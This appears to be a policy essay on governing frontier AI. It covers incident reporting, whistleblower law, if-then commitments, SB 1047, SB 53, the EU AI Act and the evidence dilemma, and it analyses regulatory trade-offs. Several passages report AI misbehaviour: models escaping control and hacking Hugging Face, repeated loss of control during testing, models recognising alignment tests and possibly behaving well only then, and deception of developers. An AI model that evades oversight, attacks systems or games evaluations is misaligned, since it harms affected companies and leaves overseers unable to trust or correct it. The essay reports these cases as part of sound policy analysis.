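Incident reporting depends on small failures happening before a large one. If several companies report that their models have tried to disable monitoring, an agency can recognise a pattern that no single company would see. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it or learning facts that would reasonably lead them to believe one had occurred.

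The definition of an incident largely determines how useful the reports are. Anthropic would include the theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It would also include a model's deception of its own developer, but only if this happened outside a test designed to elicit deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, an escape like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which horrified people in Engagious's focus groups, would not count as a loss of control if nobody was hurt. The developer might have to report it as deception if it decided that the escape showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A broader definition would capture more near misses but also produce more trivial reports. Companies that monitor their models poorly will also have less to report, so a short list of incidents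 doesn't necessarily mean that a company's models are safe.

Whistleblower protection helps a government learn about dangers that a company hides or fails to recognise. An engineer may know that managers ignored a bad test result, or that a safety team had two days to do a month's work. Existing law often protects people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, but a company may develop a dangerous model without breaking any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety even if the company had acted legally. Winter and Bullock compare it with US railway law, which protects people who report hazardous conditions.

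A company could set up an anonymous hotline and ignore the reports. It could also exploit narrow wording in the law. California's frontier AI law, for instance, gives special protection only to employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovers a problem by accident might not be covered. Anthropic proposes protecting contractors as well as employees and prohibiting agreements that stop them from reporting to the authorities.

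### Who could block a dangerous model?

The other instruments provide information, but they do not stop a company from releasing a model that everyone agrees is dangerous. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases.

Anthropic offers several possible designs instead of a single recommendation. In the most detailed one, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

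- The developer did not complete and publish the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, with temporary orders available in emergencies, and could forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk.

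That last restriction would prevent officials from inventing a danger to punish a company they disliked, but also from acting on a danger they had discovered themselves. If the developer and its evaluator both judged a model safe, the agency could act only by showing that the evaluator was unfit or had lacked time or access. It could not act if a competent evaluator with enough time and access had made an honest mistake. The proposed remedies also apply only to deployment, so they would not let the agency stop a company from training a more dangerous successor.

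Anthropic has an interest in how these rules are designed, since it would have to obey them and can afford to. It also has reason to want limits on officials' discretion. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, said the administration regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI also wants a clear procedure for blocking models, so the demand does not come only from industry.

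Other parts of the framework do not obviously serve Anthropic. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits, and states would keep their powers unless Congress passed a law at least as strong. The size test would also exempt most small competitors. The proposal therefore does not fit well with the usual worry about regulatory capture, which is that large firms use rules to burden smaller ones, but the rules may still not be strict enough.

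### If-then rules

Legislators can agree on a response to a danger before they agree on whether it will arrive. In an if-then rule, a measured capability triggers a duty that the law or the company has already specified. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons:

1. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person with no deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months.
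2. The "then" is a pair of safeguards. Determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to be able to steal it.
3. If the developer cannot provide both safeguards, it must not release or even store such a model. It would probably have to pause development when tests showed that it was getting close.

People who expect this ability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both accept the rule, because the sceptics expect to pay only for some tests. Developers also learn what to prepare, which matters because good security can take years to build.

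The weak point is measuring whether a model is dangerous. The most informative experiment would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build a biological weapon, but that would be unacceptable. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one, but laboratory trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert act as a future AI adviser and observe where the novices need help. In 2024, most evaluators used quicker tests, such as questions about biology. A poor score on these tests suggests that a model is not yet dangerous, but a model that scores well may still be unable to guide someone through months of practical work.

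A test can overstate a model's capabilities if the training data contained the answers, or understate them if the testers used the wrong prompt. The Carnegie Endowment recommends triggering the duty early to leave a safety margin, but it accepts that no test will completely rule out a dangerous capability. The chance of missing at least one dangerous model grows with the number of developers. If a test detects 90% of dangerous models (an invented figure) and ten companies each build one, the chance of detecting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, assuming the errors are independent.

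Some models may also behave differently during tests. *Notes* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a November 2026 study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the test environment looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave well only for that test, and an if-then rule that relied on the result would then fail when it was most needed. The study does not prove that the models hid anything.

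Even a reliable measurement helps only if someone is willing to act on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, including signs that a model was deceiving its developers or pretending to share their goals. It argues that AI has since met or nearly met them all, yet companies did not pause. Nobody made those commitments, and it is easy to choose the right conditions in hindsight. But the exercise illustrates how an alarming prospect can seem normal by the time it arrives. Voluntary commitments may also release a company if a less careful competitor is about to overtake it. A law could remove that exception for domestic companies, but legislators would be tempted to relax the law if the competitor were foreign.

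### How much should a government restrict now?

Supporters of permissionless innovation, including the prominent advocate and writer Adam Thierer, want companies to be free to develop AI without prior approval. Government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and leave most other problems to the courts. They argue that officials are bad at predicting technology. Winter and Bullock, who disagree with this view, offer a good example. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete, while Congress's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up much better.

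Liability after harm naturally complements this approach, but a court cannot collect damages for a global catastrophe from a bankrupt company. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would strengthen liability with punitive damages, compulsory insurance, and strict liability for certain harms, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. An insurer has to estimate the danger before it sells a policy and can demand safeguards, so compulsory insurance is a form of anticipatory regulation in which private companies do much of the assessment. It would probably work better for moderately large accidents than for extinction, which no insurer could cover.

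The precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to developers. In its strongest form, it bars a company from developing a technology until the company shows that the technology is safe. No developer could show this for very advanced AI, so the rule would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future. The EU uses a milder version that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of doing nothing.

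Some scholars defend a strong version only for the worst risks. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so there is infinite value on both sides and the calculation has no answer. But a delay would only postpone those benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and safe AI would remove them completely. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of extinction risk, and would be worthwhile on this measure if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. The comparison therefore depends on how much safer a delay would make AI. Winter and Bullock doubt that it would help much, because authoritarian states would continue their research.

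A third proposal, radical optionality, is that governments should avoid heavy restrictions for now but quickly build the ability to impose them. The argument assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be, that government will eventually have to oversee such a powerful technology, and that capable institutions take years to build. The proposal therefore calls for governments to immediately adopt reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection and flexible definitions, and to greatly improve their hiring. It supports almost unlimited public spending on these measures, even if any given one had a 95% chance of being wasted.

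Libertarians might object that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) compares this to giving officials a hammer and trusting them not to imagine nails, and admits that he cannot rule out abuse. The essay's answer is to start with powers to collect information, which are hard to misuse, and to leave out broader emergency powers. This is reasonable, but it makes the strategy less complete, because a government that learned of an immediate danger might lack the authority to stop it.

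Barnett, who works at MIRI, also wants to preserve the government's options but believes that this requires earlier restrictions. Even with an excellent agency, a government could lose the ability to restrain AI if too many untracked chips had spread around the world, if training had come to need so little computation that a small cluster could do it, or if someone had released a dangerous model. He considers the last two almost impossible to reverse. He wants governments to be able to impose a regime that bans training above a set amount of computation, moves large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restricts research that makes training more efficient, with rival countries inspecting one another.

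Those inspections may be the least realistic part. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but argues that regulating AI development worldwide is much harder because compliance is difficult to verify. Barnett acknowledges that countries may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

Winter and Bullock would impose major restrictions only once it became clear that AI posed an intolerable risk. Barnett thinks governments may be unable to recognise the point after which restrictions no longer work, and would rather act too early than too late.

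## How much evidence should come before a rule?

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to restrict dangerous AI models before any of them had caused a disaster. Opponents said there was too little evidence of the danger, and the governor vetoed it. Supporters and critics of early rules still disagree about what a government needs to know before it restricts a technology, and how it can find out.

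### The dispute over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this to include mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

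The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- before training, protect the model from theft, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol clear enough for outsiders to check whether the company followed it;
- before release, assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them;
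- refrain from releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

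Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also pointed out that nobody had developed standard tests for critical harm, so the bill would hold developers to guidance that did not exist. The second objection is harder to answer because it applies even if the danger is real.

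The legislature then amended the bill, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both members of Congress from California, still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. They did support the bill's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he did not specify what evidence would be enough.

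Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom turned to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to produce the analysis. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support, noting that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks. He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. That complaint was reasonable, because a law that also covered small models would have needed evidence about many more systems.

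### The case for waiting

A rule that comes before the evidence may target the wrong thing. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter from groups across the political spectrum, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Lofgren and Eshoo made a similar argument about weapons. They argued that federal rules can control the materials and equipment a terrorist needs, but a California law cannot stop someone in another state from putting a model online.

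Early rules can also do harm that few people notice, because nobody sees the benefits of a product that never appeared. Winter and Bullock describe critics' argument that regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that the resulting air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

These costs last longer if the law is hard to change. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that a licensing system could "calcify" and protect established companies from new competitors. But bad rules are not always permanent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

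### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case against early restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, which is a society's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on openly available models.

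Critics of nonproliferation expect it to fail because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. A government would need ever harsher restrictions to keep up. If it relied on keeping models secret, a single theft could leave society without a defence. Restrictions would also leave fewer models on the market, so one flaw could affect a huge number of products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

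Their alternative is to strengthen the places where an attack would do damage. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, which hinders a bioterrorist whether or not AI gave the instructions. Governments can help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix flaws in their software. This approach has some precedent in the automated tools that have searched for software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems.

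The two also object to restrictions on political grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they add that restrictions on AI companies burden the makers of a tool instead of the criminals who misuse it. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so even a successful restriction would gain only that much time. They accept that a few months could help defenders prepare.

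Resilience is a good strategy against many kinds of misuse, but it has two serious weaknesses. The first is that it is hard to carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in it, and that the US federal government is bad at the coordinated work it requires. It may be easier to regulate five AI companies than to secure thousands of hospitals. The second weakness is that a society cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. They also admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They consider that danger speculative and reject attempts to estimate its probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. But without either, it is also hard to show that the risk is small enough to accept.

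### Can a demand for evidence prevent its collection?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for evidence may never get it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers they discover, since the documents could be used against them in court.

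Even honest records can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers disregarded warnings partly because of those successes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many depend on industry funding. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy. Casper and colleagues point out that five of them, including Li, Newsom's adviser, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A general note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Such ties do not refute an argument, but they are a good reason to collect evidence from other sources.

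Casper and colleagues compare demands for more evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. This comparison is unfair to some sceptics, because by 1965 doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking killed people, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues' better argument depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because such rules cost less and produce the missing evidence.

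They propose 15 goals for evidence-seeking regulation. Several are familiar, such as risk assessments, outside evaluation, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Others would require developers to:

- register their most capable models, even those they use only internally;
- document how much computing power they use and where it is;
- monitor how people use a model after release, and report on it regularly;
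- describe their security measures and any procedure for shutting a model down.

Courts could also compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to match the most careful one. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined allowed this. The EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

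One objection is that the information might lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The proposals are less convincing as a complete strategy, because a report on a dangerous model does not stop the model's release.

Process rules have much broader support than the dispute over SB 1047 suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from leading developers. The main disagreement is over restrictions like SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

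### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. This differs from the Collingridge dilemma, which concerns how hard a technology becomes to change. The evidence dilemma would exist even if AI stayed easy to control, because people could still be hurt while researchers gathered data.

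More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio chaired it, and Casper and Kapoor helped write it. The report found solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's use in cyberattacks. Researchers still relied on laboratory studies, modelling and theory to assess dangers that depend on future capabilities.

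A government could wait several years, pay for many tests and remain uncertain, because a model's results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. The report calls this an "evaluation gap". Tests often overstate a model's practical usefulness because real tasks are messier, but they can also miss a dangerous ability if the model detects that it is being tested.

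### A worked example

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much a government expects to learn and how much damage could occur in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can adopt a strict rule now or decide in three years. There is a 20% chance that new models are dangerous, in which case they will cause $100 billion of harm in each of two three-year periods. The rule would prevent all of this harm but cost $15 billion per period in lost benefits. If the government adopts the rule now, it cannot repeal it.

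Acting now costs 2 × $15 billion, or $30 billion. Never acting has an expected cost of 20% × $200 billion, or $40 billion.

If the government waits, the expected harm in the first period is 20% × $100 billion, or $20 billion. Suppose it then learns for certain whether the models are dangerous, and adopts the rule only if they are. The expected cost of the rule in the second period is 20% × $15 billion, or $3 billion. Waiting therefore has a total expected cost of $23 billion and is the best choice.

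If the government learned nothing, it would still adopt the rule in the second period, because $15 billion is less than the expected harm of $20 billion. Waiting would then cost $20 billion + $15 billion, or $35 billion. Learning the truth is therefore worth $12 billion, the difference between $35 billion and $23 billion.

| Situation | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
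|---|---|---|---|
| The government learns the truth in three years | $30 billion | $23 billion | Wait |
| It learns nothing | $30 billion | $35 billion | Act now |
| It learns the truth, but the harm is irreversible | $30 billion | $40 billion | Act now |
| It learns the truth and can repeal an early rule | $18 billion | $23 billion | Act now |

In the irreversible case, copies of a dangerous model spread during the first period, so a rule made after the government learns of the danger cannot stop the harm in the second period. In the last case, the government pays $15 billion for the first period and keeps the rule only if the models are dangerous, which adds an expected $3 billion. This assumes that researchers can still study the danger while the rule is in force, which a complete ban might prevent.

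The government usually can't be sure of learning the truth in time. If q is the chance that it does, waiting costs 35 − 12q billion dollars, which beats acting now only if q is above about 42%. Suppose q is 25%. Waiting then costs $32 billion, and the government should act now. But if a reporting rule that costs $1 billion raised q to 75%, waiting would cost $27 billion, including the reporting rule, and would be the better choice. A rule that gathers evidence can thus strengthen the case for delaying a stricter one.

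The two sides disagree about almost every number in this calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can meaningfully estimate the chance of danger, assumed here to be 20%. People who fear extinction reply that the size of the harm matters more. In the irreversible case, acting now is better if the chance of danger is above 15%, but that threshold would fall to 0.15% if the harm were 100 times larger.

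They also disagree about how well a restriction would work. If it prevented only half the harm, acting now would cost $30 billion and leave $20 billion of expected harm, for a total of $50 billion, compared with $40 billion for never acting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to be only partly effective and think they might increase the risk. Finally, critics of early rules expect them to be expensive and hard to repeal, while Casper and colleagues doubt that governments will learn much without requiring companies to share what they know.

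### What did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 change?

By the end of 2025, evidence of misuse was considerably stronger than during the dispute over SB 1047. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Several developers required much less than proof of harm before adding safeguards to new models in 2025. They acted because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons.

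The evidence for a loss of control was weaker. The report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for one. The escaped OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in 2026 showed that a model could act against its developer's wishes outside the laboratory, although it did not amount to a permanent loss of control.

The attack also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They reasoned that companies would not trust a system with important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones, so dangerous behaviour would show up early and lead to a redesign. But the OpenAI model was still in testing when it hacked into other companies' computers. Supporters of resilience can reasonably reply that this was a security failure, and that better-defended companies might have stopped it.

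Other incidents took longer to become public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two more examples of the risk of underreporting: a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light after the Hugging Face attack. LawAI warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limitations and that regulators will need to interpret it broadly to catch such cases.

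SB 1047 would have required a report on any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. California's later law, SB 53, limits some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That makes the law less useful for learning about a danger in advance.

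New evidence can settle an argument only if people have said what evidence they would accept, and few did so precisely. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood AI's "marginal risks", the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. He did not say how much added risk would justify a law. The 17 researchers who called for evidence-based policy proposed a blueprint for matching policies to different conditions, but left developing it to future work.

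In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting access to AI that finds software flaws would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes", meaning unless attackers began to benefit more than defenders. A year later they acknowledged that AI might upset this balance, but they still preferred resilience and had not said how anyone would measure the change.

Advocates of early rules have been no more precise. Winter and Bullock say their preparations would become mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off, and insufficient if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, but they define neither condition. The campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe are just as vague.

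## What have the first laws of this kind achieved?

The first laws aimed at advanced AI have given governments more information and stronger grounds to ask for it. But as of late November 2026, no fines under these laws were publicly known, and no regulator was known to have used them to stop a model's release.

Such a law can succeed by four standards, each harder to meet than the last: the law passes, companies produce the documents it requires, companies change their conduct, and the risk falls. Several laws have passed, and most leading developers have produced the required documents. There is little evidence that companies have changed their conduct and almost none that the risk has fallen.

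| Law | Models or developers covered | Maximum fine | Main enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose a systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 2026 |
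| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations, for its safety duties | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Most of the AI Act concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A short part covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

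A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must give the AI Office a safety framework that covers four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

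The AI Office could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It still prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million.

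The rules survived some attempts to weaken them. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. A shortage of staff may be a bigger problem. The same article cites a Pour Demain report that judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

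### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The newer law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks what they say. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommended.

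The law defines a catastrophic risk more narrowly than most campaigners would. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that the risk must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

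According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties for unfiled reports and for false or misleading statements.

Legislators weakened SB 53 somewhat before it reached the governor. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,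 2025).

### New York and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. She and the legislature agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The agreement removed the ban and cut the fines by at least 90%.

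The final version is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

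South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry or regulates everyday uses. It also requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare to respond to accidents. A $20,000 fine would not deter any company that can afford to train such a system, so the law depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the ministry.

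### Do companies follow their published plans?

The laws are not the only reason companies have published safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before any of these laws applied to them, sixteen AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. The laws' main effect has been to make some of those promises binding. Published frameworks also make companies easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that when one developer publishes detailed capability thresholds or hires outside auditors, other developers find it harder to claim that such measures are impractical.

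OpenAI published a framework to meet SB 53's requirements but may not have followed it. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers the same four dangers as the EU code and commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each danger. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The analysis found that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in three major releases after May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra), leaving out four ratings per release, or 12 in total.

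OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its existing practices fit legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy contains no assessment of loss of control. That is a serious omission because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment.

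If the allegation is correct, the potential fines are small. They would total at most $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each missing rating. The dispute also shows why a company might promise very little in its safety plan, since OpenAI would have had no such commitment to violate if it had never mentioned risk tiers.

In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. Outsiders could detect possible violations because the documents were public, but only the attorney general can enforce the law.

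### Did the laws catch the Hugging Face attack?

Incident reporting should bring warnings like the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models to a government's attention. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of AI agents took part in a coordinated attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days. The complaint also states that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

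Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California nevertheless concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack harmed computers and a company but apparently did not harm anyone's health. The amendment that narrowed the definition therefore excluded the clearest early warning of the law's first year. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's outlet that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower one.

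The European rules worked somewhat better, though partly because OpenAI cooperated. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the company reported the attack under the AI Act even though the Act may not have required it to. Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The requirement is uncertain partly because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property. It is also uncertain partly because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models.

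Nobody outside government can count the incident reports that developers have filed in California. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymous summaries in 2027. Secrecy protects security details that could help an attacker, but it also makes the law's main source of new evidence impossible to evaluate for now.

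The attorney general's investigation revealed much more than the public reporting system had. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Most of these incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's definition, so the admission does not show that OpenAI hid 80 reportable incidents. But a law that doesn't require companies to report most losses of control cannot help a state notice a pattern among them.

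### Investigations and lawsuits

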